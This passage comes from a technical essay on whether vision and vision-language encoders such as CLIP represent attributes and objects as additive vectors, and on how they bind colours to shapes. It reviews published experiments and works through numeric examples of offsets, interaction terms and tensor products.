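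These results can hold even if the interaction term is large. Trager and colleagues prove that the additive approximation gives the same answer as the original captions whenever CLIP's preferred attribute for an image doesn't depend on which object the caption names, and its preferred object doesn't depend on which attribute the caption names. Classification only needs the right caption to score highest, so it can succeed despite large errors in the embeddings.

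An interaction term can contain a meaning that two words have only together, as when "green house" suggests a building for growing plants. Trager and colleagues averaged "green" over several objects, added the result to the vector for "house", and gave the sum to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. In the sum, "green" meant only the colour, because averaging had removed the pair's special meaning.

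Their theory connects these sums to word analogies. CLIP models the logarithm of the joint probability of a caption and an image as the dot product of their embeddings plus a constant. This is close to the equation for word2vec, with images in place of context words. If the image embeddings span the whole space, the caption embeddings are additive exactly when, for every image,

p("red car", image) / p("blue car", image) = p("red house", image) / p("blue house", image).

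In other words, colour and object must be independent given the image, under CLIP's probabilities. The equation is symmetric in captions and images, so the same argument applies to image embeddings, with captions as the context. The theory of word analogies therefore applies more directly to CLIP than to AlexNet, whose training had no such equation for concepts like "blue".

Trager and colleagues also tested offsets between images. The task was to find photographs of a particular item of clothing from a description such as "a person wearing my shirt, sitting on a couch". They took the embedding of the caption with "a shirt" in place of "my shirt", added the average embedding of five photographs of the particular shirt, and subtracted the average for all shirts. This scored 37.0 on a scale where 100 means the right photograph always comes first, compared with 28.4 for a method that trains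 a new word for each item. Without the subtraction, it scored 22.1. An offset between averages of photographs was therefore useful in new settings, even when added to a text embedding, though a score of 37 allows for large errors.

### From captions to images

Captions are an easy case, because "a red car" and "a red house" share a word. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP's image embeddings in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*. One set of images showed single objects in three shapes and three colours, and another showed birds in three colours and three sizes. For each concept, Stein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the labelled images, then checked whether an image's cosine similarities with two of these averages, such as "red" and "sphere", could predict whether it showed both concepts.

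They ran the same check on vectors that various methods had extracted without labels. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 if the images with both concepts always rank above the others.

| Source of the concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled images | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 |
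| Clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.780 | 0.629 |
| Stein and colleagues' own method | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 |

The labelled averages do well on coloured shapes even if their score is 0.971, as the paper's text gives it, rather than 1.000. Most extracted vectors do worse, including some that detect single concepts well. Vectors from matrix factorisation scored 0.907 out of 1 at separating coloured shapes that have a given concept from those that don't, but they ranked near the bottom on combinations. Stein and colleagues' method, which sets the vectors for different attributes at right angles, recovered the coloured shapes almost perfectly but had no advantage on birds.

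This check tests readout more than constant offsets, and the four points from the start of this section would pass it. A second measurement comes closer to testing additivity. For each image, Stein and colleagues found the best positive weights for its concept vectors and measured the distance between the weighted sum and the embedding. For birds, the average distance was 0.462 with the labelled averages and 0.545 with random vectors. Two random vectors can account for almost none of an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, so 0.545 is roughly the length of the embeddings, and colour and size account for only a small part of it. Much of the rest presumably reflects species, pose and background, which the test can't separate from interaction.

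Stein and colleagues also observed that colour vectors are nearly perpendicular to shape vectors, and they give a theorem to explain why. But the theorem assumes that the embedding of every combination is an independent random vector, so that a red square has nothing in common with a red circle. Averages over the rows and columns of a grid of such embeddings are nearly perpendicular because random directions in a high-dimensional space are. Nearly perpendicular concept vectors are therefore weak evidence for additivity on their own. On a ten-by-ten grid, random embeddings would produce them too, even though an additive model would fit those embeddings with an R² of only about 0.18.

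Another difficulty is that CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, which places them all on a sphere, while a sum of vectors usually lands off it. Suppose one concept rotates an embedding by 30 degrees and another rotates it by 50 degrees in the same plane. Together they rotate it by 80 degrees, but adding their straight-line offsets to the original embedding gives a point 0.44 away from the correct one. The error is roughly the product of the two angles in radians, so it is negligible for small rotations.

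In 2025 Davide Berasi and colleagues introduced Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings to deal with this curvature in image embeddings. The method projects the embeddings onto a flat surface that touches the sphere near their centre, adds the concept vectors there, and maps the result back to the sphere. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes the method as splitting image embeddings into directions for objects and attributes, then recombining them to recognise new pairs. A model could, for example, recognise blue squares after seeing only other blue things and other squares. If this works where straight sums fail, the concepts still combine in a regular way, but their vectors add up only approximately.

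### Why generalisation could require additivity

So far, additivity has been something to look for in trained networks. Uselis and colleagues, whose theorem came up earlier in outline, instead ask when a network must have it. A cat on a person is a common photograph and a person on a cat is a rare one, but we expect the same detector for "person" to work on both. They propose three requirements for probes that generalise in this way:

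1. Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, there is some region of the embedding space that the probes assign to it.
2. Transferability: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the combinations correctly.
3. Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem assumes that the encoder is fixed, that each of k concepts has two values, and that gradient descent trains linear probes with the standard logistic loss. It covers two rules about which training sets are allowed. One allows any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 of the 2^k combinations, which is just over half. The other allows any set made up of an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. If the three requirements hold under either rule, the embeddings are exactly additive and the offsets for different concepts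 are at right angles.

The proof is easiest to follow with the anchor sets, using the probe for stripes as an example. If the anchor has no stripes, exactly one training image has them. Gradient descent on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, so the one striped image must lie exactly at the edge of the margin. Every combination of concepts is the only example on its side of the boundary in some training set, and stability makes the boundary the same for all training sets. All the embeddings therefore lie exactly at the edge of the margin, on one side or the other.

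The weights w of the widest-margin boundary are also parallel to the shortest line from the lone example to the region spanned by the others. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must end at the anchor. Adding stripes therefore shifts the embedding by the same offset, 2w/|w|², whatever else the image contains. The right angles follow because changing another concept must not change the embedding's distance from the boundary for stripes.

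In such a network, the probe's weights point in the same direction as the concept's offset, so researchers could use either probe weights or differences of averages. Pahde and colleagues found that the two diverge in VGG16, which suggests that real convolutional layers don't closely match this ideal.

The earlier example of stripes and brightness shows why additivity isn't enough without the right angles. If brightness is either 0 or 1, the four embeddings in that example are:

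| | Plain | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bright | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

These embeddings are exactly additive, but the offsets for stripes, (1, 0), and brightness, (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart. Whether a probe for stripes transfers to a combination left out of training depends on which combination it is. If we leave out the bright, plain image, the widest-margin boundary is at a first activation of 0.5, and the probe wrongly classifies that image as striped. If we leave out the bright, striped image instead, the probe subtracts the second activation from the first and classifies all four images correctly.

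The theorem applies only to perfect generalisation, so it doesn't establish how close to additive an encoder must be if its probes are right 95% of the time. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation, and no trained probe gives exactly the same probabilities after retraining on different images. Without stability, interactions can be large even when classification is perfect. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that linear probes classify without error but whose R² is as low as 0.32.

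They also prove a converse, that additive embeddings with right angles between concepts are sufficient for generalisation under the same conditions. Additivity is therefore a reasonable target when designing encoders. But the theorem doesn't imply that training on photographs will produce additivity, since a trained network may not meet the three requirements.

### How additive current encoders are

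Uselis and colleagues then measured how close more than two dozen pretrained encoders come to this ideal. Some, from the CLIP and SigLIP families, learned to match images with text. Others, from the DINO family, learned from images alone. The main tests used three datasets with complete grids:

| Dataset | Images show | Concepts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | simple coloured shapes | 6 | 180,000 |
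| MPI3D | photographed objects on a robot arm | 7 | 64,800 |
| PUG-Animal | computer-generated animals in varied settings | 4 | 39,168 |

They adjusted the embeddings in two ways before computing R². First, they trained linear probes for the concepts and kept only the part of each embedding that the probes use. This removes information unrelated to the concepts, but R² then describes only that part of the embedding.

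Second, they whitened the embeddings, because otherwise a few directions with large variation can dominate the score. In an example that Uselis and colleagues constructed, the embeddings contained no information about one of two concepts, yet R² was 0.991. Whitening reduced it to 0.564. Whitening can also raise the score. For the four points at the start of this section, R² rises from 0.86 to 0.92 because their interaction term lies close to the direction in which they vary most.

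The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6. They all scored higher than the untrained control, a large CLIP-style transformer with random weights, which scored between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset. On grids this large, an additive fit to unrelated random vectors would explain less than 1% of the variance, so the control's score must come from regularities in the images that remain in the embeddings even when the weights are random.

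Training makes embeddings more additive, but about half the variance remains unexplained. This remainder consists of interactions between the concepts, because these datasets have one image per combination and no unlabelled backgrounds or poses vary. Uselis and colleagues found that the remainder is spread over many directions and conclude that it has no structure, but systematic interactions can also need many directions. PUG-Animal has 68 animals and 64 settings, so the interactions between these two concepts alone could fill thousands of dimensions.

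They also measured the angles between concepts by centring the vectors for each concept's values and averaging the absolute cosines between different concepts' vectors. An average of 0 means the vectors are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line.

| | Within a concept | Across concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoders | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Untrained encoder | higher than across concepts | 0.32 |

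The gap between the two columns is partly built into the measure. If a concept has only two values, such as large and small, centring makes their vectors exact opposites, so their absolute cosine is always 1. For three evenly spread values, it is 0.5. The comparison between the rows is more informative. It shows that training brought the offsets of different concepts much closer to right angles. Random directions would be even closer, since two random vectors with 768 entries have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

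Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three datasets, probes tended to be more accurate when the encoder had a higher R², and the untrained encoder had the lowest R² and accuracy. The pattern held when they trained the probes on 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though accuracy rose less where it was close to perfect.

This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that additivity causes better generalisation. The encoders also differ in size and training data, and a better encoder might improve on both measures for other reasons. Both measures use the same probes, so if an encoder's probes fail to find the concepts, accuracy falls and R² is computed on a poorly chosen part of the embedding. A stronger test would compare encoders trained to differ only in how additive they are.

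The shared probes can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared when Uselis and colleagues used CLIP-style text embeddings as probes, with no further training. One of these tests used ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with an adjective and a noun. Many pairings of its 80 adjectives and 80 nouns have no images, so they estimated the vectors by solving a system of linear equations instead of averaging. The untrained encoder's R² was below 0.1, and the pretrained encoders scored substantially higher. However, the test fitted 160 word vectors to only 3,243 images, so chance could account for about 0.05 of any score.

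### Sums of regions

A moderate R² leaves open what structure the embeddings have. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which an embedding is a sum of points within regions instead of a sum of steps along fixed directions.

The idea comes from the attention heads in transformers. Each head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, so its output lies within their convex hull, which is a triangle if there are three vectors. The network then adds the outputs of several heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these regions, which is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each.

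Suppose one head takes a weighted average of the vectors for red, yellow and blue, and another does the same for fur, metal and glass. An orange, furry object might be halfway between red and yellow in the first triangle and at the fur corner of the second, and its activation is the sum of those two points. If each colour has a fixed point in the first triangle and each material has a fixed point in the second, the embeddings are additive and R² is 1. In this case, the grid test cannot distinguish the two accounts.

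The two accounts differ beyond the points on the grid. If a concept is a direction, a network can represent more of it by going further in that direction, but if it is a corner of a region, a large step along a concept vector would go past the corner to activations that no image can produce. Fel and colleagues also propose that only a few regions are active at a time and that the selection depends on the image. A vector for "red" measured on cars might then not apply to photographs that use different regions. This would create interaction terms, although nobody has shown that it explains the ones that Uselis and colleagues measured.

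Fel and colleagues studied the activations that DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, computes for small patches of an image. Uselis and colleagues, who studied one embedding for the whole image, treat the two sets of results as complementary. They also point out a weakness of the hypothesis, that the same activations can often be split into regions in more than one way.

### Transformers and convolutional encoders

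The encoders Uselis and colleagues list are all vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them. Trager and colleagues used a version of CLIP whose text and image encoders are both transformers. In their main text, Stein and colleagues call their image encoder just "CLIP", which comes in transformer and convolutional versions. The numbers above are therefore evidence about vision models in general only if architecture makes little difference.

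The necessity theorem doesn't depend on architecture, so it would apply to AlexNet or ResNet-50 if their embeddings met the three requirements. The hypothesis about regions depends on attention, so it has less bearing on ordinary convolutional classifiers. ResNet-50 averages its last grid of activations, but gives every position the same weight and computes only one average. The convolutional version of CLIP is an exception because its last step uses several attention heads.

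In a convolutional network, the result of the grid test would also depend on whether we measured before or after averaging over positions. Suppose a layer has one filter for each of ten shapes, and a filter's activation is 1 at the position of its shape and 0 everywhere else. If we put all the activations in one vector, the vectors for a square on the left and a square on the right share no nonzero entries. With ten shapes in ten positions, R² is 0.18, the same as the average for random vectors, even though the layer represents both shape and position perfectly. If we instead average each filter's activations over all positions, R² is 1, but the information about position is lost. Convolution itself can therefore cause a low score before averaging, and averaging can raise the score by discarding a concept.

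The training objective may matter more than the architecture. Uselis and colleagues ran a simulation with no encoder, adjusting the embeddings directly to reduce a separate classification loss for each concept. Most of the resulting embeddings had an R² of at least 0.7. Li and colleagues similarly found that the activations for "bird" and "cat" add up in the last layer of a ResNet, and their networks also learned to output each label separately. AlexNet learned to give each photograph a single label, with no separate loss for colours or textures, so we can't infer from either result how additive AlexNet's concepts should be.

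A direct comparison would run the same three datasets through a convolutional classifier, a transformer trained on the same labels, and untrained copies of both. Comparing averaged activations at several depths would show at which depth any additivity arises, and training more copies with a separate label for each concept would show how much of it depends on the training objective. The comparison would still cover only simple scenes. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) notes that earlier work on such sums mostly used images with a single object.

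## Context and binding: where addition fails

An additive factorisation gives "red" a single vector and adds it to the embedding of every red thing. This looks doubtful because red wine and red tomatoes are different colours. Pictures of two objects cause a worse problem, since a sum of concept vectors doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. CLIP's image embeddings contain this information, but in a form that a sum of one vector per concept can't produce.

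### Red wine and red tomatoes

Misra, Gupta and Hebert (2017), in *From Red Wine to Red Tomato*, argue that an attribute's appearance depends on the object that has it. Besides the wine and tomato of the title, they note that a small elephant is much larger than a small snake. The size example is weak evidence against addition. If a network represents size on a logarithmic scale, "small" could subtract the same amount from the typical size of each animal, and the small elephant would still be larger. The colour example is harder to reconcile with addition. White wine is pale yellow and red wine is dark purple, while an unripe tomato is green and a ripe one is scarlet. The two changes could have the same offset only in a layer that represents the category "red" instead of the actual colours.

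Misra and colleagues trained linear probes for the 115 attributes and 245 objects in MIT-States on the activations of a convolutional network. They then trained a second, smaller network to combine the probes' weights, for example turning the weights for "large" and "elephant" into weights for "large elephant". They trained this network on 1,292 pairs and tested it on photographs of 700 other pairs. It chose the right pair 13.1% of the time, compared with 9.8% for multiplying the attribute's probability by the object's and 0.14% for chance.

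The main comparison doesn't include a plain sum of probe weights, but multiplying probabilities comes close to one. Suppose one softmax classifier gives the probabilities of the attributes and another gives those of the objects. For attribute a and object o,

log p(a) + log p(o) = (w_a + w_o) · h + b_a + b_o − Z(h),

where h is the list of activations and Z(h) is the same for every pair. The pair with the highest product is therefore also the pair whose summed weights and constants give the highest score. Misra and colleagues used a different kind of linear classifier, for which this holds only roughly.

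*Attributes as Operators* (Nagarajan and Grauman, 2018) included the softmax version among its baselines. Its own method represents each object as a vector with 300 entries and each attribute as a matrix that multiplies the object's vector. Unlike an added vector, a matrix can shift different objects by different amounts. Suppose "church" is (1, 0), "shoe" is (0, 1), and the matrix for "old" has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 1). An old church is then (1, 2) and an old shoe is (1, 1), so "old" adds (0, 2) to the church and (1, 0) to the shoe.

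A 300 by 300 matrix is flexible, but it has 90,000 entries to learn, and each attribute in the MIT-States training set occurs with only about ten objects. Nagarajan and Grauman therefore added several penalties to the training. One encourages a sliced red apple to have the same vector as a red sliced apple, and another encourages "blunt" to undo "sharp".

The methods were tested on photographs of unseen pairs from MIT-States and a collection of shoe images. One version of the test allowed only unseen pairs as answers, and the other allowed all pairs.

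| Method | MIT-States, unseen pairs | MIT-States, all pairs | Shoes, unseen pairs | Shoes, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of softmax probabilities | 13.9% | 2.8% | 49.9% | 4.8% |
| Network combining word embeddings | 14.8% | 5.7% | 37.4% | 9.4% |
| Matrices, basic training | 14.2% | 2.1% | 46.2% | 13.1% |
| Matrices, full training | 12.0% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 23.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities, which amounts to adding probe weights, beats the fully trained matrices when the answer has to be an unseen pair, but not when any pair is allowed. Nagarajan and Grauman consider the second test more realistic, because a short list of answers can make the attribute irrelevant. For example, all the iguanas in their test photographs are young, so a program can get "young iguana" right just by recognising the iguana.

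However, most of the matrices' advantage comes from an extra training loss, which requires that classifiers can recover both the attribute and the object from the combined vector. Adding this loss alone to the basic training raised accuracy on MIT-States from 2.1% to 9.5% when all pairs were allowed. A fair comparison would use an additive model trained with the same loss, but the paper doesn't report one. The results show that photographs of new combinations are hard to recognise, but not that addition is the reason.

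Later methods have surpassed those in both studies. *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (2022) found that CLIP, with no training for the task, matched or beat earlier approaches to composing concepts. In 2023 Nihal Nayak, Peilin Yu and Stephen Bach adapted CLIP by learning an input vector for each attribute and each object and having its text encoder combine them. Still, on MIT-States, Trager and colleagues got better results by adding an attribute vector and an object vector than by using CLIP's full captions.

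### Rotation

Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, compared addition with its alternatives more directly. They trained networks to complete analogies between pictures: given a, b and c, the network has to draw d. An encoder f turns each picture into an embedding, a rule predicts the embedding of d, and a decoder draws the result. All three rules start from f(c) and add something to it:

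- The additive rule adds the offset f(b) − f(a), as in the parallelogram test.
- The multiplicative rule adds weighted sums of products, each multiplying an entry of the offset by an entry of f(c).
- The deep rule adds the output of a small network that takes both the offset and f(c) as input.

The team trained a separate encoder for each rule, so the additive encoder could learn whatever arrangement made addition work best. The pictures showed coloured shapes, and the analogies rotated, enlarged or moved them. The team also applied each change several times in a row. The errors below are squared pixel differences between the drawing and the correct picture.

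| Rule | Rotation, 1 step | Rotation, 4 steps | Scaling, 1 step | Scaling, 4 steps | Translation, 1 step | Translation, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8.39 | 21.5 | 5.57 | 14.6 | 5.44 | 7.45 |
| Multiplicative | 8.04 | 14.2 | 4.36 | 14.8 | 4.24 | 6.90 |
| Deep | 1.98 | 2.87 | 3.97 | 11.9 | 3.84 | 4.61 |

Addition works tolerably well for moving shapes but fails for rotating them. A rotating object eventually returns to its starting orientation, but adding the same offset repeatedly never leads back to the starting point. Suppose the embedding places orientations on a circle, and a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1). The offset is (−1, 1). Adding it again gives (−1, 2), but the correct point is (−1, 0). After four quarter turns, the sum is (−3, 4) instead of (1, 0). The months of the year cause the same problem in word embeddings.

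The offset doesn't determine the direction of the turn. On the same circle, (−1, 1) also takes (0, −1) to (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn the other way. No rule that uses only the offset and f(c) could distinguish the two turns, so the encoder trained with the deep rule must represent orientation by more than a single circle. Reed and colleagues believe that the multiplicative rule could also learn rotation in principle, and that it did poorly because it is hard to train.

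The encoder in this test had no convolutional layers. In another test, with a convolutional encoder, the additive rule transferred animation poses from one video-game character to another. Newer image generators produce far better pictures than these networks did, but repeatedly adding the same vector still cannot trace a circle.

### Two scenes with the same vector

So far each picture has contained one object. With two, a network also needs binding, which means representing which properties belong to which object. Pure addition makes this impossible. If a scene's embedding is the sum of its concept vectors, then a red square and a blue circle give

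u(red) + u(square) + u(blue) + u(circle),

and a blue square and a red circle give the same four vectors in a different order. The sums are equal, so no probe of any kind can tell the scenes apart. More dimensions or more training wouldn't help, as long as the embedding remains a sum.

A natural repair is to give each concept one vector for the left side of the picture and another for the right. The two scenes then have different embeddings, but a linear probe still can't reliably detect the colour of the square. Consider four scenes:

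| Scene | Left | Right | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red square | blue circle | red |
| B | blue circle | red square | red |
| C | blue square | red circle | blue |
| D | red circle | blue square | blue |

Scenes A and B each contain a red square and a blue circle, with the positions swapped between them. Scenes C and D do the same with a blue square and a red circle. Each pair therefore contains red, blue, square and circle once on the left and once on the right. If each embedding is a sum of concept vectors, even with separate vectors for left and right, the embeddings of A and B have the same total as those of C and D, and so do a linear probe's scores. A probe for "the square is red" would need positive scores for A and B and negative scores for C and D, which would make the totals different, so it can get at most three of the four right. If a linear probe succeeds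 on all four, the embedding can't be such a sum.

### CLIP and swapped captions

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models that match images with text can bind attributes to objects. For each photograph of two labelled objects, the model chooses between two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Over 28,748 choices, CLIP was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Flava scored 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%. Some correct answers may not depend on the photograph, since a model could reject a caption that mentions a "crouched door" just because the phrase is odd.

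Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to training. CLIP is trained to pick out an image's caption from a batch that also contains other images' captions. The batch is unlikely to include the same caption with its adjectives swapped, so CLIP can usually find the right one just by detecting which concepts are present. When the team shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets, most models still matched images and captions almost as well. Adding reordered captions and very similar images to the training batches improved the results on attributes and relations.

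In 2024 Martha Lewis and colleagues also studied binding in CLIP, using controlled scenes with two objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, read that work as attributing CLIP's failures to weak compositional reasoning, and they propose a different diagnosis. They first confirmed the failure on computer-generated scenes. CLIP preferred the correct caption to the swapped one 56% of the time on CLEVR (simple coloured shapes) and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE (pairs of animals).

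Then they left out the captions and trained linear probes on the image embeddings alone. Each probe had to detect the attribute of one kind of object, such as the colour of the cube, including in combinations it had not seen in training. The probes were 96% accurate on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE, where guessing would give 12%. Probes on the text embeddings were 100% accurate on both. In PUG:SPARE an animal's attribute doesn't depend on which side it is on, so a sum of position-specific concept vectors is unlikely to explain such high accuracy.

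Two embeddings can both contain the binding even if their dot product doesn't reflect whether the bindings agree. Suppose the image embedding is (1, b, 0) and the caption embedding is (1, 0, b′). The first entry stands for the concepts present, and b and b′ are each 1 or −1, depending on which object has which colour. The dot product is 1 whether or not b and b′ agree. A linear transformation that moves the caption's third entry to second place changes the dot product to 1 + bb′, which is 2 for the correct caption and 0 for the swapped one. Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's matching by training a linear transformation of the text embeddings on swapped captions, without changing the encoders.

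The 12% in their comparison is the accuracy of guessing, so it doesn't show how well a probe would do on an untrained encoder. Their next paper includes that control, with a somewhat different measure: a probe succeeds on a scene if it ranks both objects present above all absent ones. Probes succeeded on 96% of scenes with CLIP's image embeddings and on 71% with those of an untrained encoder. Much of the binding that a probe can detect therefore comes from the picture and the architecture rather than from training.

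### Adding objects instead of concepts

That next paper, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, by the same three researchers, asks what form the binding takes. They propose that the embedding of a scene is close to a sum with one vector per object:

z(red square, blue circle) ≈ u(red square) + u(blue circle).

This sum distinguishes the swapped scenes as long as u(red square) isn't itself just u(red) + u(square). To estimate an object's vector, they averaged the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it, either regardless of position or separately for each position. They estimated concept vectors in the same way. On PUG:SPARE, the sums explained the following shares of the variance (R²):

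| Vectors added | Encoder | Ignoring position | Using position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per object | untrained | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One per object | CLIP | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| One per concept | untrained | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| One per concept | CLIP | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Training makes the embeddings more additive for both objects and concepts. For CLIP, the sum of two object vectors was closest to the correct scene 93% of the time, compared with 25% for the untrained encoder. The results for DINOv2 object sums were similar, at 78% and 86%.

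R² doesn't measure whether the concept sum contains the binding, so the score of 0.71 may make the sum look more successful than it is. After the concept vectors were subtracted from CLIP's image embeddings, the accuracy of new probes trained on the remainder fell from 94% to 5% for single concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced both to 2% or less. Most of the information about binding is therefore in the interaction term, which the concept sum leaves out. This arrangement is not specific to trained networks, since subtracting the concepts in the untrained encoder lowered accuracy for objects only from 71% to 66%.

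### Replacing one object with another

If scenes are sums of objects, we should be able to edit an embedding by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. To turn the red square in a scene into a green one, for example, we would compute

z(scene) − u(red square) + u(green square).

The researchers made such edits and looked for the closest embedding among all the scenes in the dataset. The original scene remained a possible answer, which makes this a stricter test than the usual word-analogy test, where the input words are excluded. They also applied probes, trained on unedited embeddings, to see whether these detected the intended objects. The results for a standard version of CLIP depended heavily on whether the two objects shared a colour or a shape:

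| Images | Objects | Closest scene correct | Probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | nothing in common | 100% | 98% |
| CLEVR | shared colour or shape | 38% | 77% |
| CLEVR, flat shapes | nothing in common | 99% | 98% |
| CLEVR, flat shapes | shared colour or shape | 14% | 68% |

When the objects had nothing in common, even edits made with vectors from pictures of a single object gave the correct scene 97% of the time on CLEVR. This is some of the best evidence that vector arithmetic on image embeddings can work as intended.

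Edits also failed in scenes where the objects shared a property. If scenes were exact sums of object vectors, it wouldn't matter whether the other object was also red. The researchers suggest that the contributions of similar objects interfere with each other. This could happen if some entries of the embedding encode whether a colour is present but not how many objects have it. Suppose an entry is 1 if anything in the scene is red. Editing the embedding to replace a red cube with a blue one subtracts about 1 from this entry, even if a red sphere is still there. This would also explain why smaller edits often worked better in these scenes, since subtracting only part of the vector removes less of the red that should stay.

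A more realistic test used 625 product photographs made by an image generator. Each showed two objects whose patterns varied, such as a striped mug and a floral vase. Edited embeddings were closest to the correct photograph 68% of the time, compared with 0.16% by chance. The sums therefore work beyond simple shapes, though less reliably.

### Predicting objects the model hasn't combined

A separate vector for every object avoids the binding problem, but every combination of concepts then needs its own vector, so we lose much of the benefit of reusing the same concept vectors. We would like a rule that produces the vector for a green square from the vectors for "green" and "square", without any pictures of green squares.

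To look for one, the researchers trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its concepts. They held out some objects, predicted the embeddings of scenes made up only of those objects, and applied the probes to the predictions. The probes detected the right concepts up to 97% of the time for CLIP's image embeddings and 100% for DINOv2's, but the right objects at most 17% and 10% of the time, respectively. Two other kinds of predictor, both based on decision trees, did no better than 3% on images.

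The researchers conclude that CLIP combines concepts into objects in a complicated way that differs from one combination to the next. This would also explain the trouble with captions, because the image and text encoders would each have to learn the same complicated rule. But the failure of a few predictors doesn't prove that no simple rule exists. The image datasets also contain few objects to learn from, with 24 in CLEVR and 96 in PUG:SPARE.

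### Multiplying concept vectors

To find out whether embedding models can learn a simpler rule, the researchers trained their own. In each model, one transformer encoded a scene with up to two objects, written as a list of symbols, and another encoded a query such as "red" or "red square". They trained the models on some of the possible objects and tested them on scenes containing only other objects. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised new ones accurately after training on about half. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough.

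These models had an advantage over CLIP because their training included queries with swapped properties as wrong answers. The difference from CLIP may therefore be due as much to the training task as to the share of combinations the models saw.

The next step was to find a formula for the embeddings of the models that generalised. For two objects with colours c₁ and c₂ and shapes s₁ and s₂, the researchers compared three:

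- Additive: u(c₁) + u(s₁) + u(c₂) + u(s₂)
- Products within objects: the additive formula plus v₁(c₁) ⊙ v₁(s₁) + v₂(c₂) ⊙ v₂(s₂)
- Global product: the additive formula plus v₁(c₁) ⊙ v₁(s₁) ⊙ v₂(c₂) ⊙ v₂(s₂)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying vectors entry by entry, and v₁ and v₂ are separate sets of concept vectors for the first and second object. We can see what multiplication adds with a single set of vectors: red = (2, 1), blue = (1, 2), square = (3, 1) and circle = (1, 3).

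| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four vectors | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| Product within each object | (6, 1) and (1, 6) | (3, 2) and (2, 3) |
| Sum of the two products | (7, 7) | (5, 5) |

The sums of products differ because each product is specific to a combination. The global product distinguishes the scenes only if the first and second objects have separate sets of vectors, v₁ and v₂. With a single set, multiplying all four vectors gives (6, 6) for both scenes, since order doesn't matter in multiplication either. If "red" is (3, 1) when it describes the second object, the product for the blue square and red circle is (9, 6) instead.

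All three formulas predicted concepts well. The additive formula failed to predict which new objects were present, while both product formulas succeeded and the global product did best. The additive formula has no separate vectors for the first and second object, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But the argument with scenes A to D shows that including separate vectors wouldn't be enough for linear probes to recognise objects in either position. Across about 500 models, those that recognised new objects more accurately also tended to fit the global product better.

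For CLIP and DINOv2, however, the global product recovered concepts but almost no objects. A network can bind by multiplication, but the evidence so far suggests that these two encoders don't use the global product to do it.

### Tensor products

Binding by multiplication is a much older idea. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed representing a structure as a sum of tensor products. The tensor product of two vectors is a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. For red = (2, 1) and square = (3, 1), the table has the rows (6, 2) and (3, 1). Its diagonal, 6 and 1, is the entry-by-entry product from the previous example.

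Adding the table for the blue circle gives the rows (7, 5) and (5, 7). A blue square and a red circle give (5, 7) and (7, 5). In either table, 3/8 of the first column minus 1/8 of the second is the colour of the square: (2, 1), or red, for the first scene and (1, 2), or blue, for the second. The weights work because they give 1 when applied to "square" and 0 when applied to "circle". A linear readout can therefore recover the binding exactly if the network has already multiplied the concepts.

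The drawback of the tensor product is its size. Two vectors with 500 entries each have a tensor product with 250,000 entries, while multiplying them entry by entry keeps the length at 500. Nagarajan and Grauman's matrices also combine attributes and objects by multiplication, since each entry of the result is a sum of products of the attribute's numbers and the object's.

### Binding in convolutional networks

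The 2026 experiments mostly used transformers. They also used mostly synthetic scenes, because testing binding requires a complete set of combinations. The model most like a convolutional network had convolutional layers followed by eight transformer layers, and was trained on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders. It also generalised to new objects, and the global product again fitted its embeddings well, even when the squares were noisy and overlapped.

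An ordinary convolutional classifier could bind in a different way. Suppose a layer has one filter for red, one for blue, one for square and one for circle. Before averaging over positions, the binding is easy to see, because "red" and "square" have high activations in the same place. After averaging, the two swapped scenes have the same four numbers. But suppose a later filter computes

max(0, red + square − 1)

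at every position. Like the simplified car detector, this filter acts as a logical "and", and averaging preserves the difference between a scene that contains a red square and one that doesn't. For inputs of 0 and 1, the expression equals red × square, so the rectifier does the work that multiplication does in the formulas above.

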